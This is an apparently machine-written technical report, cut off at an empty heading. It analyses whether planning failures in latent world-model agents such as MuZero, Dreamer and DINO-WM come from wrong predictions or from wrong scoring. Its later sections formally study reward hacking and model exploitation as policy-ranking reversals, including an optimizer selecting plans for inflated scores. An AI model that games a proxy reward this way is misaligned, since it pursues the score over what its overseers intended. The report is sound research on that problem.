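# Whether misprediction and misclassification separate in latent-space planners

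## How a latent-space planner scores a plan, and where the score can go wrong

A latent-space planner is a program that chooses actions by using a neural network to predict their results. It turns an observation, such as a camera image, into a list of numbers, computes how a candidate plan would change those numbers, and scores the predicted result. Programs of this kind play Go and chess at superhuman strength, collect diamonds in the video game Minecraft, and control simulated robot arms.

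Sometimes the plan with the best score turns out badly, and the result alone doesn't show which of two errors caused it. The planner may have been wrong about where the plan would lead, which is misprediction. Or it may have predicted the outcome correctly, but the scoring function rated that bad outcome highly, which is misclassification.

The basic terms come from reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from numerical rewards. At each time step, the program takes an action, and the environment moves from its current state to a new one and returns a reward. A policy is a rule that assigns actions, or probabilities of actions, to states. *What model does MuZero learn?* (He, Moerland and colleagues, 2023) uses the standard definition of the value of a state under a policy, which is the expected sum r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … of all the rewards that follow, where the discount factor γ, a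 number between 0 and 1, makes distant rewards count for less.

A planner that works from images rarely has access to the state itself, so it uses three components to score a plan. The encoder converts an observation into a latent state, a vector that represents the situation. The dynamics model takes a latent state and an action and predicts the next latent state. The head turns a latent state into a score. It may be a network that estimates reward or value, a classifier that outputs a probability of success, or a formula for the distance to a goal.

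Suppose a simulated robot has to push a T-shaped block into a given position. The encoder E converts the current image o into a latent state E(o). A plan is a sequence of actions a₀, a₁, a₂ and so on. The planner uses the dynamics model h to compute h(E(o), a₀), then applies h to that output and a₁, and repeats this for each remaining action without using any new images. The head then scores the last latent state, called the predicted latent p.

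If the robot carries out the plan, the encoder maps the resulting camera image to a second vector for the same moment, the realized latent z. In *Reinforced Planning with Latent World Models*, Sommer and Schilling (2026) call a latent model exact if the predicted and realized latents always match, meaning that h(E(s), a) = E(T(s, a)) for every state s and action a, where T gives the environment's actual next state. Trained models only approximate this, and small errors accumulate over longer plans because the dynamics model takes its own earlier predictions as input.

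### MuZero

MuZero is a DeepMind program that learned Go, chess, shogi and 57 Atari video games without access to their rules. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou et al., 2019) describes its three networks. The representation function is the encoder. The dynamics function, or dynamics model, contains the reward head and outputs the next latent state and the immediate reward. The value head is in a separate prediction function, which takes a latent state and outputs a value and a policy, which is a probability for each possible next action.

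To find a good plan MuZero uses Monte Carlo tree search, which grows a tree of possible futures one node at a time. Each node holds a latent state and each branch an action. The root is the encoding of the present observation. In every round the program walks down the tree, taking at each node the action with the highest

Q + k · P · √(total visits) / (1 + visits to this action)

Q is the average score, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, of the paths that have gone through the action so far. P is the probability that the policy network gives it. The factor k starts at 1.25 and barely moves, reaching about 1.29 after 800 rounds. The second term steers the search towards actions that the policy network favours and the search has seldom tried. When the walk reaches the edge of the tree, the dynamics model adds a node there and the prediction function evaluates it. The path as a whole then gets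 the score

r₁ + γr₂ + … + γˡ⁻¹rₗ + γˡv

that is, the predicted rewards along its l steps plus the predicted value v at its end, and the program updates Q for the branches it passed. After 800 rounds in a board game, or 50 in Atari, it picks its move according to how often the search visited each action at the root.

Training uses segments of recorded play. The encoder processes the first observation in a segment, and the dynamics model applies the next five recorded actions. An optimizer adjusts all the networks together so that the predicted rewards match the observed ones, the values match the final result of the game (in Atari, the next several rewards plus a search estimate), and the policies match the choices of the search. The loss does not compare an unrolled latent state with the encoding of the later observation. Schrittwieser and colleagues write that the latent state has "no semantics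 of environment state attached to it". The program filters out illegal moves only at the root, and deeper in the tree the search can continue past the end of the game.

### Dreamer

The Dreamer family of agents does its searching in advance. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2023) presents DreamerV3, whose latent state combines a running summary of the past with a representation of the current image. The encoder computes this representation from the summary and the image, while the dynamics predictor has to produce it from the summary alone. Training reduces the difference between the two outputs through a consistency loss, which switches off when the difference falls below 1 nat (about 1.44 bits). A decoder reconstructs the image from the latent state, which forces the state to include visual detail, and a reward head learns to reproduce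 recorded rewards.

Two further networks, an actor that chooses actions and a critic that estimates value, learn from latent sequences generated by the dynamics model, known as imagined sequences. Each sequence starts from the encoding of a recorded observation and runs to a horizon of 16 steps without any further images. The reward head scores each step, the critic estimates the return beyond the horizon, and training makes the actor more likely to repeat actions whose return exceeded the critic's estimate. In the real environment, the agent samples actions from the actor "without lookahead planning".

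Strictly, then, Dreamer does not plan when it acts, so Sommer and Schilling leave it out of their comparison of planners. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a survey of the field, classes this kind of training as "background planning". That broader sense of planning suits this report better because both kinds are exposed to error in the same way. In both, an optimizer pushes up a score that a head computes from predicted latents. A faulty score in MuZero's search affects one move, since the next search starts from a fresh observation, but in Dreamer it alters the policy until further training corrects it.

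The latest version, Dreamer 4, learns in stages (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, 2025, *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*). The encoder first learns to reconstruct video frames and is then frozen. The dynamics model learns to predict the frozen encoder's outputs, and the reward head and an initial policy learn from recorded play. In the last stage, the policy improves on imagined sequences alone, while a value head learns to predict the returns that the reward head assigns to them. This stage includes no real outcomes to compare with the imagined ones, so it cannot detect where they differ. The resulting agent obtained diamonds in Minecraft, which takes more than 20,000 mouse and keyboard actions, without acting in the game during training.

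### Planning towards a goal image

Other planners don't use rewards. The user supplies a picture of the desired result, and the planner searches for actions that end in a latent state close to the encoding of that picture.

*DINO-WM* (Zhou, Pan and colleagues, 2024) uses a pretrained encoder, DINOv2, and keeps it frozen. DINOv2 is a general-purpose vision network that turns each frame into 196 patches of 384 numbers each. Only the dynamics model is trained on data from the environment. Its only loss is the consistency loss, which is the squared distance between the latent state it predicts and the encoding of the next recorded frame. The head is a fixed formula, ‖p − g‖², where g is the encoded goal.

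*LeWorldModel* (Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues, 2026) keeps the distance formula but trains the encoder and the dynamics model together on prediction error. With that loss alone, the encoder could map every image to the same vector, which would make prediction perfect but useless. A second loss term prevents this collapse by pushing the latent states towards a Gaussian distribution, which keeps them spread out.

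Both systems search with the cross-entropy method (CEM). The program draws a set of action sequences from a Gaussian distribution, runs each through the dynamics model, and computes the distance of each end point from the goal. It keeps the best few, fits the mean and covariance to them, and draws again. With 100 sequences per round and ten rounds, a search took DINO-WM 53 seconds on a single graphics card. The robot then executes the first few actions, takes a new picture and plans again, which is called model predictive control.

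Zhou and colleagues found that replanning, rather than executing the whole plan blindly, raised success from 80 to 98 per cent in a maze, from 74 to 96 per cent in a task with two rooms and a door, and from 86 to 90 per cent in block pushing. A new picture corrects the latent state from which prediction starts but doesn't change the distance formula, so the gain suggests that misprediction caused some of the failures. The evidence is weak because replanning also gives the program more searches and more chances to recover.

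The systems differ most in what each component learns from:

| System | Encoder | Dynamics model | Head |
|---|---|---|---|
| MuZero | Errors in reward, value and policy | The same errors | Observed rewards; game results, or later rewards plus search estimates |
| DreamerV3 | Image reconstruction, reward prediction, a weak consistency term | Consistency with the next encoding; also reconstruction and reward errors | Reward: recorded rewards. Critic: imagined returns, and recorded rewards at lower weight |
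| Dreamer 4 | Image reconstruction, then frozen | Prediction of encoded frames; later also recorded actions and rewards | Reward: recorded rewards. Value: imagined returns |
| DINO-WM | None (ready-made DINOv2) | Consistency with the next encoding | None (distance formula) |
| LeWorldModel | Prediction error and the term against collapse | Consistency with the next encoding | None (distance formula) |

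MuZero's networks are trained only on signals from the task, not to predict what later screens look like. DINO-WM is trained to predict what comes next, but its training gives it no information about which differences between two images matter to the user.

### Splitting the error

Write c for the head and C for the plan's true merit, the score that the real outcome deserves on the property the head is meant to measure (the intended concept). The error in the plan's score is c(p) − C, and it splits exactly:

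c(p) − C = [c(p) − c(z)] + [c(z) − C]

The two copies of c(z) cancel, so the identity holds for any head and any dynamics model. Misprediction is c(p) − c(z), which disappears when the head scores the realized latent instead of the predicted one. Misclassification, or concept error, is the remaining c(z) − C. The same split works for MuZero, whose score adds up rewards along a path, if one replaces each latent state on the path with the encoding of what the program observed at that step.

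Suppose the goal is to make diamond, a common example in discussions of AI goals because it seems easy to define. Arbital's *Ontology identification problem* measures the amount of diamond by counting the carbon atoms that are covalently bound to four other carbon atoms. The head should output 1 for diamond and 0 for anything else. One available action would produce a lump of glass. In system A, the dynamics model wrongly predicts diamond, and the head correctly labels that prediction as diamond. In system B, the dynamics model correctly predicts glass, but the head labels the glass as diamond. Both systems score the action 1 instead of 0, and both take it.

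When each camera is shown the real glass, System A's head outputs 0, so its misprediction is 1 − 0 = 1 and its misclassification is 0 − 0 = 0. System B's head outputs 1, so its misprediction is 1 − 1 = 0 and its misclassification is 1 − 0 = 1. System A needs more training data on what the action does. With more of that data, System B could still take the action unless someone corrects its labels.

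When both components are faulty, misprediction can be 0 even though the prediction is wrong. A system with A's dynamics model and B's head, for example, predicts diamond, gets glass, and scores both as 1. Its misprediction is 0 because a correct prediction would have earned the same score. Misprediction in this sense covers only faults in the predicted latent that change the head's score. Misprediction and misclassification can also have opposite signs. If an action yields a real diamond with an odd cut, the dynamics model may predict an ordinary diamond (score 1) while the head fails to recognise the odd one (score 0). Misprediction is then +1 and misclassification is −1, so they cancel and the plan's score is right by accident.

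Another approach is to ask whether the predicted latent itself depicts a diamond, and to blame the head only if it mislabels that prediction. This requires a true merit for an outcome that never happened. *Learning the Reward Function for a Misspecified Model* (Talvitie, 2018) gives an example where none exists. In a simple shooting game, hitting the centre of a target earns 20 points and any other hit earns 10. The dynamics model predicts each pixel from a patch of surrounding pixels too small to show the approaching bullet, so it generates garbled pictures of explosions that never appear in the real game. A reward function could assign any number to such a picture and still be perfectly accurate for the game. Talvitie first derives a conventional error bound, which avoids this problem by adding and subtracting the learned reward on real states, as the identity above does. This leaves one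 term for reward error in the states the environment actually reaches and another for error in the dynamics. Talvitie finds this bound too pessimistic, because a wrongly predicted state does little harm if the reward assigned to it is still reasonable. The paper's new bound instead compares the learned reward in each predicted state with the real reward at the same step, so it measures the whole error, c(p) − C in the present notation, without splitting it.

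Planners compare plans, so an error that raises every score equally doesn't change which plan is chosen. Misprediction and misclassification matter when they vary enough between plans to reverse a ranking. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) bases its definitions on such reversals. A learned model of the environment's transitions is exploitable if two policies rank in one order under the model and in the opposite order under the true transitions, with the same reward function. Reward hacking is defined the same way, except that the transitions stay fixed and the two policies rank in opposite orders under two reward functions. System A is an example of an exploitable model, and system B is an example of reward hacking. A trained planner usually has both an imperfect dynamics model and an imperfect head, and its optimizer selects for high scores regardless of what makes them high.

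Min, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Low Prediction Error Misleads Planning*, measured the quantities in the identity for several latent models, including LeWorldModel and DINO-WM. They executed 300 candidate plans in a simulator, restoring it to the same starting state each time. For each plan, they recorded the head's score for the predicted latent, its score for the realized latent, and the physical error at the end, such as the block's distance from its target. Squared latent distances and physical errors have no common unit and can't be subtracted, so Min and colleagues compare rankings instead. If scores of realized latents order the plans much better than scores of predicted latents do, the error comes from prediction. If scores of realized latents also order the plans badly, the error comes from the encoder and the distance formula.

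### Whether the split can be measured, and which part dominates

The split always works as arithmetic, but its terms may be unavailable or may not measure what their names suggest. Computing c(z) requires a real outcome and an encoder whose output the head can score in the same way as a predicted latent. DINO-WM is a favourable case because training pulls predicted latents directly towards encodings. MuZero is harder because its training has no such pull, although its value head does learn from fresh encodings as well as unrolled latents. A MuZero path that runs past the end of the game also has no realized latent. Latent states can also be relabelled without changing any prediction, which makes it doubtful what a given vector represents. A reward head scores a state, whereas a value head also forecasts later rewards, so a value head's error on a realized latent need not mean that it has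 misclassified glass as diamond. Whether the split is well defined and measurable therefore has to be checked for each system.

The other question is how much of the gap between imagined and real returns comes from the dynamics model and how much from the reward model. *On Training in Imagination* (Timor, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues, 2026) lists this first among the open problems for Dreamer-type agents, and notes that earlier work treated the two models as a single object and tuned it by experiment. The answer matters for budgeting because a record of what happened typically costs less than a judgement of how good it was, which may require a human annotator or an expert. A better dynamics model fixes system A, which will then predict glass and avoid the action, but it doesn't help system B. Whether misclassification becomes the main source of error as planners improve therefore depends on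 whether their encoders and heads improve as quickly as their dynamics models.

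## What the training objectives fix about predictions and labels

The case for treating misprediction and misclassification as separate errors begins with a bound on how wrong a planner's values can be. Gelada, Kumar and colleagues (2019), in *DeepMDP*, proved it for latent models that train on two losses. The reward loss is the gap between the real reward for an action and the reward that the head computes from the encoding of the current state. The transition loss is the distance between the latent state that the dynamics model predicts and the encoding of the state that actually follows. (If outcomes are random, this loss compares two distributions by the Wasserstein distance, which is the least total movement that turns one into the other.)

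Let ρ be the largest reward error over all states and actions, and δ the largest transition error. Then

value error ≤ (ρ + γKδ) / (1 − γ)

where γ is the discount factor and K is the steepness of the model's value function, the most that the value can change per unit of distance in latent space. Mathematicians call K a Lipschitz constant.

If ρ = 0.01, δ = 0.02 and γ = 0.95, the bound is (0.01 + 0.95 × 5 × 0.02) / 0.05 = 2.1 with a steepness of 5 and 0.58 with a steepness of 1. The reward error contributes 0.2 in both cases, while the transition error's contribution falls from 1.9 to 0.38.

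The step that separates misprediction from misclassification also separates the two terms. After one action, the real and modelled values differ by the reward error plus γ times the difference between the real value of the next state and the modelled value of the predicted latent. Adding and subtracting the modelled value of the realized latent splits this latter difference into two parts. One part is at most Kδ, because the predicted and realized latents are at most δ apart. The other is the original value error, now at the next state. If G is the largest value error anywhere, then G ≤ ρ + γ(G + Kδ), and solving for G gives the bound.

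Because the reward loss uses encodings, ρ measures the head's error in labeling real outcomes. This error measures misclassification only if the recorded rewards match the intended concept. If the people who recorded the rewards mistook glass for diamond, a head that repeats their mistake has ρ = 0 even though it misclassifies glass.

The two terms also share components. Both depend on the encoder, which could lower the transition loss by mapping all observations to nearly the same vector, but this would raise the reward loss. In one experiment by Gelada and colleagues, competition between the two losses kept the optimizer in local minima early in training. The steepness K depends on the reward head. If the reward head has steepness S and the dynamics model has steepness L, the value function of the model's optimal policy has a steepness of at most S / (1 − γL). With S = 1 and γ = 0.95, this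 bound is 1.9 for L = 0.5 and 6.9 for L = 0.9.

The transition error δ also means little without K, the steepness of the value function. Stretching every latent state by a factor of five multiplies δ by five and divides K by five, so the bound stays at 2.1. Lowering the bound to 0.58 requires a flatter value function at the same transition error.

### How reward error grows along a plan

The DeepMDP bound gives one number for the whole future. Song and Cai (2026), in *Understanding Rollout Error in Graph World Models*, bound the error at each step. A dynamics model that starts from the correct latent state adds an error of at most δ at each step and multiplies its existing error by at most L. After k steps, the predicted latent can be off by up to δ(1 + L + L² + … + Lᵏ⁻¹). The reward error at that step is at most S times this latent error, plus ρ.

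Suppose again that δ = 0.02, ρ = 0.01 and S = 1. The reward error is at most 0.01 at the start of the plan. After 15 steps, the bound is 0.17 if L = 0.9, 0.31 if L = 1, and 0.65 if L = 1.1. The reward head is as accurate as it was at the start, and the whole increase comes from its inputs, but an engineer who checked only the predicted rewards could easily conclude that the head gets worse later in the plan. For a plan of H steps with L = 1 and no discounting, the total error is at most SδH(H − 1)/2 + ρH. The two terms are 2.4 and 0.16 over 16 steps, and 9.92 and 0.32 over 32 steps.

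Song and Cai assume that each latent state and action has one true next latent state. An encoder that discards information can violate this assumption. If it maps two different scenes to the same vector, the same action can lead from that vector to two different encodings. *Beyond a single latent space* (2026) drops the assumption and measures one-step errors only along the path the environment actually took. Its bound still requires the limit on the dynamics model's steepness to hold at encodings and also at predicted latents, where there may be no data.

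For planners with a goal image, *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (2026) bounds the misprediction term directly. If g is the encoded goal, then

‖p − g‖² − ‖z − g‖² = (p − z) · (p + z − 2g)

If every latent state has length at most B, the imagined score ‖p − g‖² and the realized score ‖z − g‖² differ by at most 4B‖p − z‖, so accurate prediction brings them close together. The bound does not establish whether ‖z − g‖² is a sensible measure of success. Both scores could agree closely and still rank a badly placed block above a well-placed one.

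These results support separation in principle, but they are only upper limits, and the actual errors can be far smaller. Timor and colleagues derived a similar two-term bound for agents that train in imagination and tested it on 525 small problems. The bound held on all of them, but at the median it overshot the real gap by a factor of about 29 on one benchmark and 286 on the other. The bound also requires γL(1 + P) < 1, where P is the steepness of the policy. With γ = 0.95 and P = 1, L must be below about 0.53, so the dynamics model has to shrink differences between states by nearly half at every step. Each term can overshoot by a different factor, so we can't tell from their ratio which error did more damage.

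Nobody can measure the largest error over all states of a large task, so Gelada and colleagues also prove a bound that uses the average error over the states a policy visits. This bound doesn't show how accurate the values are in states the policy rarely reaches, which a search has to score when it compares many unusual plans.

### Value equivalence

MuZero has no transition loss, and the theory that best describes its training requires correct values but doesn't constrain the latent states. *Proper Value Equivalence* (Grimm, Barreto and colleagues, 2021) starts from the Bellman operator, which improves an estimate v of future value by looking one step ahead. For a policy π and a state s, the operator returns the expected reward for the policy's action plus γ times the expected value of v at the next state. A model is value equivalent to the environment, for a set of policies and a set of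 functions v, if its Bellman operators return the same results as the environment's for every policy and function in those sets. Fewer models qualify as the sets grow, and only a perfect model qualifies when they include all policies and all functions.

Proper value equivalence drops the separate set of functions. It requires each policy in the set to have the same value function in the model as in the environment. Many models can meet this requirement, even for all policies at once. If the colour of a wall never affects reward, for instance, a model may predict any sequence of wall colours. Grimm and colleagues proved that an optimal policy in any such model is also optimal in the environment, and that matching the values of all deterministic policies is enough to guarantee this.

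A large distance between p and z therefore doesn't prove that the score is faulty, since the two may differ only in the wall. Matching values alone also doesn't determine how much of a value comes from the reward head and how much from the state the dynamics model predicts. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 0 followed by a state worth 1 gives an action a value of 0.9, and so does a reward of 0.9 followed by a state worth 0. MuZero's separate reward loss penalizes this particular exchange, but Talvitie points out that even the best predictions of reward might come from dynamics unrelated to the environment's.

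Grimm and colleagues showed that, under mild assumptions, MuZero's loss is an upper bound on a loss for proper value equivalence. But *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) reports a 2025 finding that minimizing the loss MuZero computes from samples doesn't generally minimize the value loss it stands in for. The survey adds that pure value training does nothing to keep a model accurate once the policy changes, and He and colleagues measured such failures in trained agents.

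### Relabelling predicted latents

A stronger argument against separation applies even if every reward and value is correct. Suppose a planner's encoder maps glass to 0 and diamond to 1, and its head outputs the number it receives. A second planner has the same encoder, but its dynamics model outputs 1 − x wherever the first planner's outputs x, and its head outputs 1 minus its input. In plans of more than one step, the second dynamics model first converts its own previous output back to the encoder's numbering. The two changes cancel, so every plan gets the same score from both planners.

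The same trick works with any invertible map M. If we replace each predicted latent p with M(p) and have the head apply M⁻¹ before scoring, the new score is c(M⁻¹(M(p))) = c(p). A training loss that depends only on the scores of predicted latents is the same for both versions, so training could produce either.

They give opposite diagnoses of the same failure. Take an action that yields glass although the original dynamics model predicts diamond:

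| Version | Predicted latent | Its score | Realized latent | Its score | Misprediction | Misclassification |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Relabelled | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Both versions give the plan a score of 1 when the correct score is 0. The error is entirely misprediction in the original and entirely misclassification in the relabelled version, although every plan's score is the same in both. A loss on the rewards and values of predicted latents therefore can't determine which component is at fault.

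MuZero's actual loss is a little more restrictive. Schrittwieser and colleagues define it as a sum over a training segment that includes step zero, where the value head scores a fresh encoding, so a head that reversed its output for every input would get those values wrong. The relabelling is still possible if the dynamics model also marks its outputs, say with an extra coordinate that is 0 in encodings and 1 in predicted latents, because the head can then reverse its output only for marked latents. In that case c(z) is a usable reference for observations like those in training, and a tester can still compute c(p) − c(z). However, the distance between p and z remains arbitrary, and when c(p) is wrong, the loss doesn't determine whether the dynamics model produced the wrong vector or the head scored the right one incorrectly.

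Applying M to the encoder's output as well leaves c(p) and c(z) unchanged, so the split between misprediction and misclassification still holds. It fails only when predicted latents can follow a different code from encodings, which a consistency loss directly penalizes.

### The order of accounting

Even when predictions and encodings share a code, the identity used so far is only one of two ways to divide the error. Write C(p) for the true merit of the outcome that the predicted latent depicts. Then

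c(p) − C = [c(p) − c(z)] + [c(z) − C]

c(p) − C = [c(p) − C(p)] + [C(p) − C]

The first line evaluates the head on the real outcome, and the second on the imagined one. Song and Cai use both in one paper. They insert the true reward of the predicted state to bound planning regret, and the learned reward of the true state to bound the error of latent rollouts. Either choice gives a valid bound on the total, but the shares attributed to misprediction and misclassification can differ completely.

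The planner in the earlier example predicts diamond, gets glass and labels both as diamond. In the first line, its whole error is misclassification. In the second, the head's error is 0 because it labelled the imagined diamond correctly, and misprediction accounts for the full error of 1. The lines correspond to two orders of repair, and each attributes the whole error to the component repaired second. If engineers fix the dynamics model first, the score stays wrong until they also fix the head, which matches the first line. The second line matches the reverse order.

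The second line has a further problem when the predicted latent matches no real state. Let glass encode at 0 and diamond at 1 as before, and let the dynamics model predict 0.5 for an action that yields glass. A head that labels latents above 0.4 as diamond classifies all real glass and diamond correctly, and so does a head with a threshold of 0.6. But the first head gives this plan a score of 1, so the planner may choose it, while the second gives it 0 and the misprediction does no harm.

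With the lower threshold, the first line counts the whole error as misprediction, because the head would have scored real glass as 0. The second line requires C(0.5), the true merit of an object that doesn't exist. The prediction was wrong if 0.5 counts as diamond, and the label was wrong if it counts as glass. No observation can decide between them, so the question of whether the label was wrong has no answer here. This case is the latent-space counterpart of the garbled explosions in Talvitie's shooting game.

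The first convention is better for measurement because it tests the head only on outcomes that occurred. However, it counts some effects of the head as misprediction, such as where the head's threshold happens to lie between the real cases. Either raising the threshold or improving the prediction would prevent this failure.

Latents like 0.5 can arise in ordinary training. Suppose an action yields glass half the time and diamond half the time, and the current observation doesn't indicate which. Under a squared-distance loss, predicting 0 or 1 gives an average loss of 0.5, while always predicting 0.5 gives a loss of 0.25. Training therefore moves the prediction toward the average of the two real encodings. A model that outputs a distribution and samples from it can predict glass on some runs and diamond on others, which avoids this source of unreal states.

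### What ties predicted latents to observations

EfficientZero, a modified MuZero that learns each Atari game from two hours of play, adds a loss that MuZero lacks. It unrolls the dynamics model for five steps and pulls each predicted latent towards the encoding of the corresponding screen. In *Mastering Atari Games with Limited Data*, Ye, Liu and colleagues (2021) argue that MuZero's three losses train the dynamics model too weakly. Rewards are single numbers and often sparse, value targets are noisy because they rely on the network's own estimates, and policy targets come from the search. The encoding of the next screen gives the model at least a few hundred numbers to match.

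The consistency loss compares the predicted latent p with z after both pass through a shared network called a projector and p passes through another small network. If the projector discards some difference between the two latents, the loss doesn't penalize that difference, but the value head's output may still depend on it. A low consistency loss is therefore good evidence that p and z are similar, but weaker evidence that they will get the same score.

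The loss for TD-MPC2, a planner for simulated robots, adds the squared distance between the predicted latent and the encoding to separate losses for reward and value (Hansen, Su and Wang, 2023, *TD-MPC2*). A stop-gradient prevents this distance term from moving the target encoding towards the prediction. Later steps in a segment can have less weight, so the loss may constrain predictions least where errors have had the most time to build up. TD-MPC2 also divides each latent state into groups of positive numbers, with each group summing to 1. This keeps the values within bounds but still allows latents that match no real state. For example, if glass lies near (1, 0) and diamond near (0, 1), the midpoint (0.5, 0.5) is also allowed.

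Dreamer combines a consistency loss, in the form of a divergence term, with image reconstruction. Reconstruction preserves even details that a value-equivalent model could ignore, such as wall colour. The decoder also lets a person turn a predicted latent into a picture. But if the latent matches no real state, the picture depends on how the decoder responds to an input outside its training, so it can't show what 0.5 stands for. Hansen and colleagues left out the decoder because predicting raw observations over long horizons is difficult and doesn't necessarily improve control.

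DINO-WM's frozen encoder gives the firmest tie. Its dynamics model can lower its loss only by predicting encodings that never change, and its distance formula can't learn to undo a relabelling. The systems also differ in which latents the head learns from:

| System | Tie between predicted latents and observations | Latents on which the reward or value head trains |
|---|---|---|
| MuZero | None | An encoding at the first step, then predicted latents |
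| EfficientZero | Consistency loss after a projector | An encoding at the first step, then predicted latents |
| TD-MPC2 | Squared distance between latents | An encoding at the first step, then predicted latents |
| DreamerV3 | Reconstruction and a divergence term | Reward head: encodings. Critic: mainly imagined latents |
| DINO-WM | Squared distance to frozen encodings | None, since the head is a fixed formula |

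### Training the head on predictions or on encodings

The head scores predicted latents during planning, which is a good reason to train it on them. *HaM-World* (2026) gives this reason for training its reward head on the predicted next latent, although its value head learns from encodings. The TD-MPC2 pseudocode in *stable-worldmodel* (2026), a software platform for such models, feeds predicted latents to the reward and value heads after the first step but computes the value targets from encodings of the real next observations.

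A head trained on predictions can learn to compensate for their errors. If the dynamics model always predicts 0.5 before glass, the head learns to map 0.5 to 0, and the plan gets the right score. If glass and diamond each follow a prediction of 0.5 half the time, the head learns to output 0.5, which is the correct average reward.

EfficientZero applies the same idea to timing. In the Atari game Pong, once a player has missed the ball, it's easy to predict that they will lose the point but hard to predict the exact frame. Ye and colleagues therefore train a network to take the sequence of predicted latents and output the sum of the rewards up to each step. Predicting the loss a few frames too early or late then has little effect on the score of a longer plan.

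Talvitie's experiments show how much planning can improve when the reward function learns to compensate for the dynamics model's errors. With a dynamics model that garbled the game's explosions, planning failed even when the reward function followed the rules exactly. Planning did about as well as with a perfect model when the reward function was trained on the dynamics model's garbled screens and the dynamics model was also trained on its own predictions.

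When a head is trained only on a dynamics model's predictions, a correct score no longer implies a correct prediction. Suppose a real diamond encodes as 1, but the dynamics model regularly predicts 0.5 before diamond and 1 before glass. The head learns to score 1 as glass. If engineers then install a better dynamics model that predicts 1 before diamond, the old head scores diamonds as glass. It does the same with the encoding of a real diamond, so a test on realized latents reports misclassification even though the system's original scores were all correct. The head also can't correct for every prediction error. If the dynamics model predicts the same latent before glass and before diamond, a head that receives only that latent can't tell them apart, even if the starting images would have distinguished them.

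Training on encodings avoids this confusion. The head learns from encodings of real glass and real diamond, so c(z) measures its labelling and c(p) − c(z) measures the effect of the prediction. The generic training objective in Song and Cai has this form. The reward model learns from encodings and then scores imagined latents during planning. But such a head gets no training at 0.5. Its output there depends on how the network interpolates, and an optimizer that compares thousands of plans will favour those for which the interpolated value is too high.

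Dreamer-type agents depend heavily on how such a head behaves in imagination, because their policies learn from its scores there. *Biased Dreams* (2026) found that Dreamer-type models predicted rewards accurately while receiving observations but overestimated them in imagination, apparently because the imagined latents drifted towards familiar, high-reward regions. In those regions, a head can label its input exactly as it learned to and still score the plan too highly.

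## Proofs about attributing a failure to one error or the other

A planner fails when it ranks a bad plan above a better one, so one way to attribute the failure is to identify which component reversed the ranking. For pairs of policies, *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* defines model exploitation as a reversal caused by a wrong transition model and reward hacking as a reversal caused by a wrong reward function.

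Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) introduced the definition of reward hacking in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*. They call a proxy reward hackable if it reverses the true ranking of any two policies in the set being considered. In their example, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 point to the owner. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms. A proxy that rewards the attic and the bedroom is unhackable, provided that the robot either cleans a room or leaves it alone. This proxy sometimes gives different scores to policies the owner values equally, but it never reverses the owner's preference.

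That second proxy becomes hackable if the robot can also clean rooms with some probability. The proxy assigns 0.5 to cleaning only the attic half the time and 0 to cleaning only the kitchen every time, while the owner values the first at 0.5 and the second at 1.

Skalse and colleagues proved that this problem is general. Their theorem covers any set of policies that contains an open region, meaning a policy and all those whose action probabilities are close enough to its own. On such a set, two reward functions avoid every reversal, where they rank a pair of policies in opposite orders, only if they rank all the policies identically or one of them gives every policy the same value. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* proves the same for transition models. At any policy, the true return and the imagined return each have a direction of steepest increase. If these directions differ, some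 small change to the policy raises one return and lowers the other, which is a reversal. If they agree throughout an open region, the two rankings agree everywhere, because returns are ratios of polynomials in the action probabilities, and such functions can't agree in one region and differ in another. The result still holds when only near-optimal or nearly deterministic policies are considered, since both sets contain open regions.

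These theorems make both kinds of reversal nearly unavoidable, so we can't use them to determine which one dominates. They also don't show that a planner will ever encounter the reversed pair, or that the reversal will be large. Skalse and colleagues caution that hackability is far from a guarantee of hacking.

### Finite sets and safe horizons

A planner with a fixed depth and a fixed list of actions chooses among finitely many plans. Skalse and colleagues proved that, on finite sets of policies, every reward function has a harmless imperfect proxy. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* corrects this theorem by excluding sets where policies differ along only one dimension of behaviour. Transition models have no such guarantee. The counterexample is a two-state task with three policies, one of which earns the reward in both states, one in a single state and one in neither. Their returns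 have that order under every transition model, so no model can produce a ranking that differs from the true one, even harmlessly.

The guarantee fails in that task, but this is good for planning, because no misprediction could reverse a ranking there. An accurate enough model also can't reverse any strict preference within a finite set of policies. This holds if unequal true returns differ by at least g and the model misjudges each return by at most g/2. But g may be tiny when a search compares thousands of plans.

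*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* also gives a guarantee for every set of policies, finite or not, if we ignore reversals below some tolerance ε. Let rewards lie between 0 and 1, and let d be the largest total variation distance between the true and learned transitions, which is the most that their probabilities for any set of next states can differ. No reversal larger than ε on both sides can occur as long as the effective horizon 1/(1 − γ) is at most

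H = ½ [1 + ε + √((1 − ε)² + 4ε/d)]

For ε = 1, this safe horizon is 11 steps when d = 0.01 and 101 steps when d = 0.0001. Planning about ten times further ahead requires a model about a hundred times more accurate. No formula based on d and ε alone can guarantee a longer horizon, but most cases are less severe than the worst case. In a three-state problem with γ = 0.9, the largest reversals for two exploitable models were 0.66 and 4.35, compared with the theorem's bounds of 8.79 and 8.52.

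The safe horizon assumes an exact reward function. It comes from a more general bound by Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, which covers both errors. If the learned reward is off by at most ρ, then

value error ≤ 1/(1 − γ) − (1 − ρ)/(1 − γ(1 − d))

With γ = 0.9, a reward error of 0.1 alone gives a bound of 1 on the value error, and a transition error of 0.1 alone gives 4.74. Together they give 5.26, less than the sum of 5.74. In the worst case, the real environment stays in a state with a reward of 1 at every step, while the learned model underestimates that reward and also predicts a constant chance of moving to a state with no reward. Once the model predicts that move, underestimating the first state's reward adds no further error. The reward error therefore accounts for 1 if we count it first and 0.53 if we count it second, so the bound has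 no unique division between the two errors, even though Lobel and Parr proved that it cannot be tightened.

### Redescribing a wrong prediction as a wrong reward

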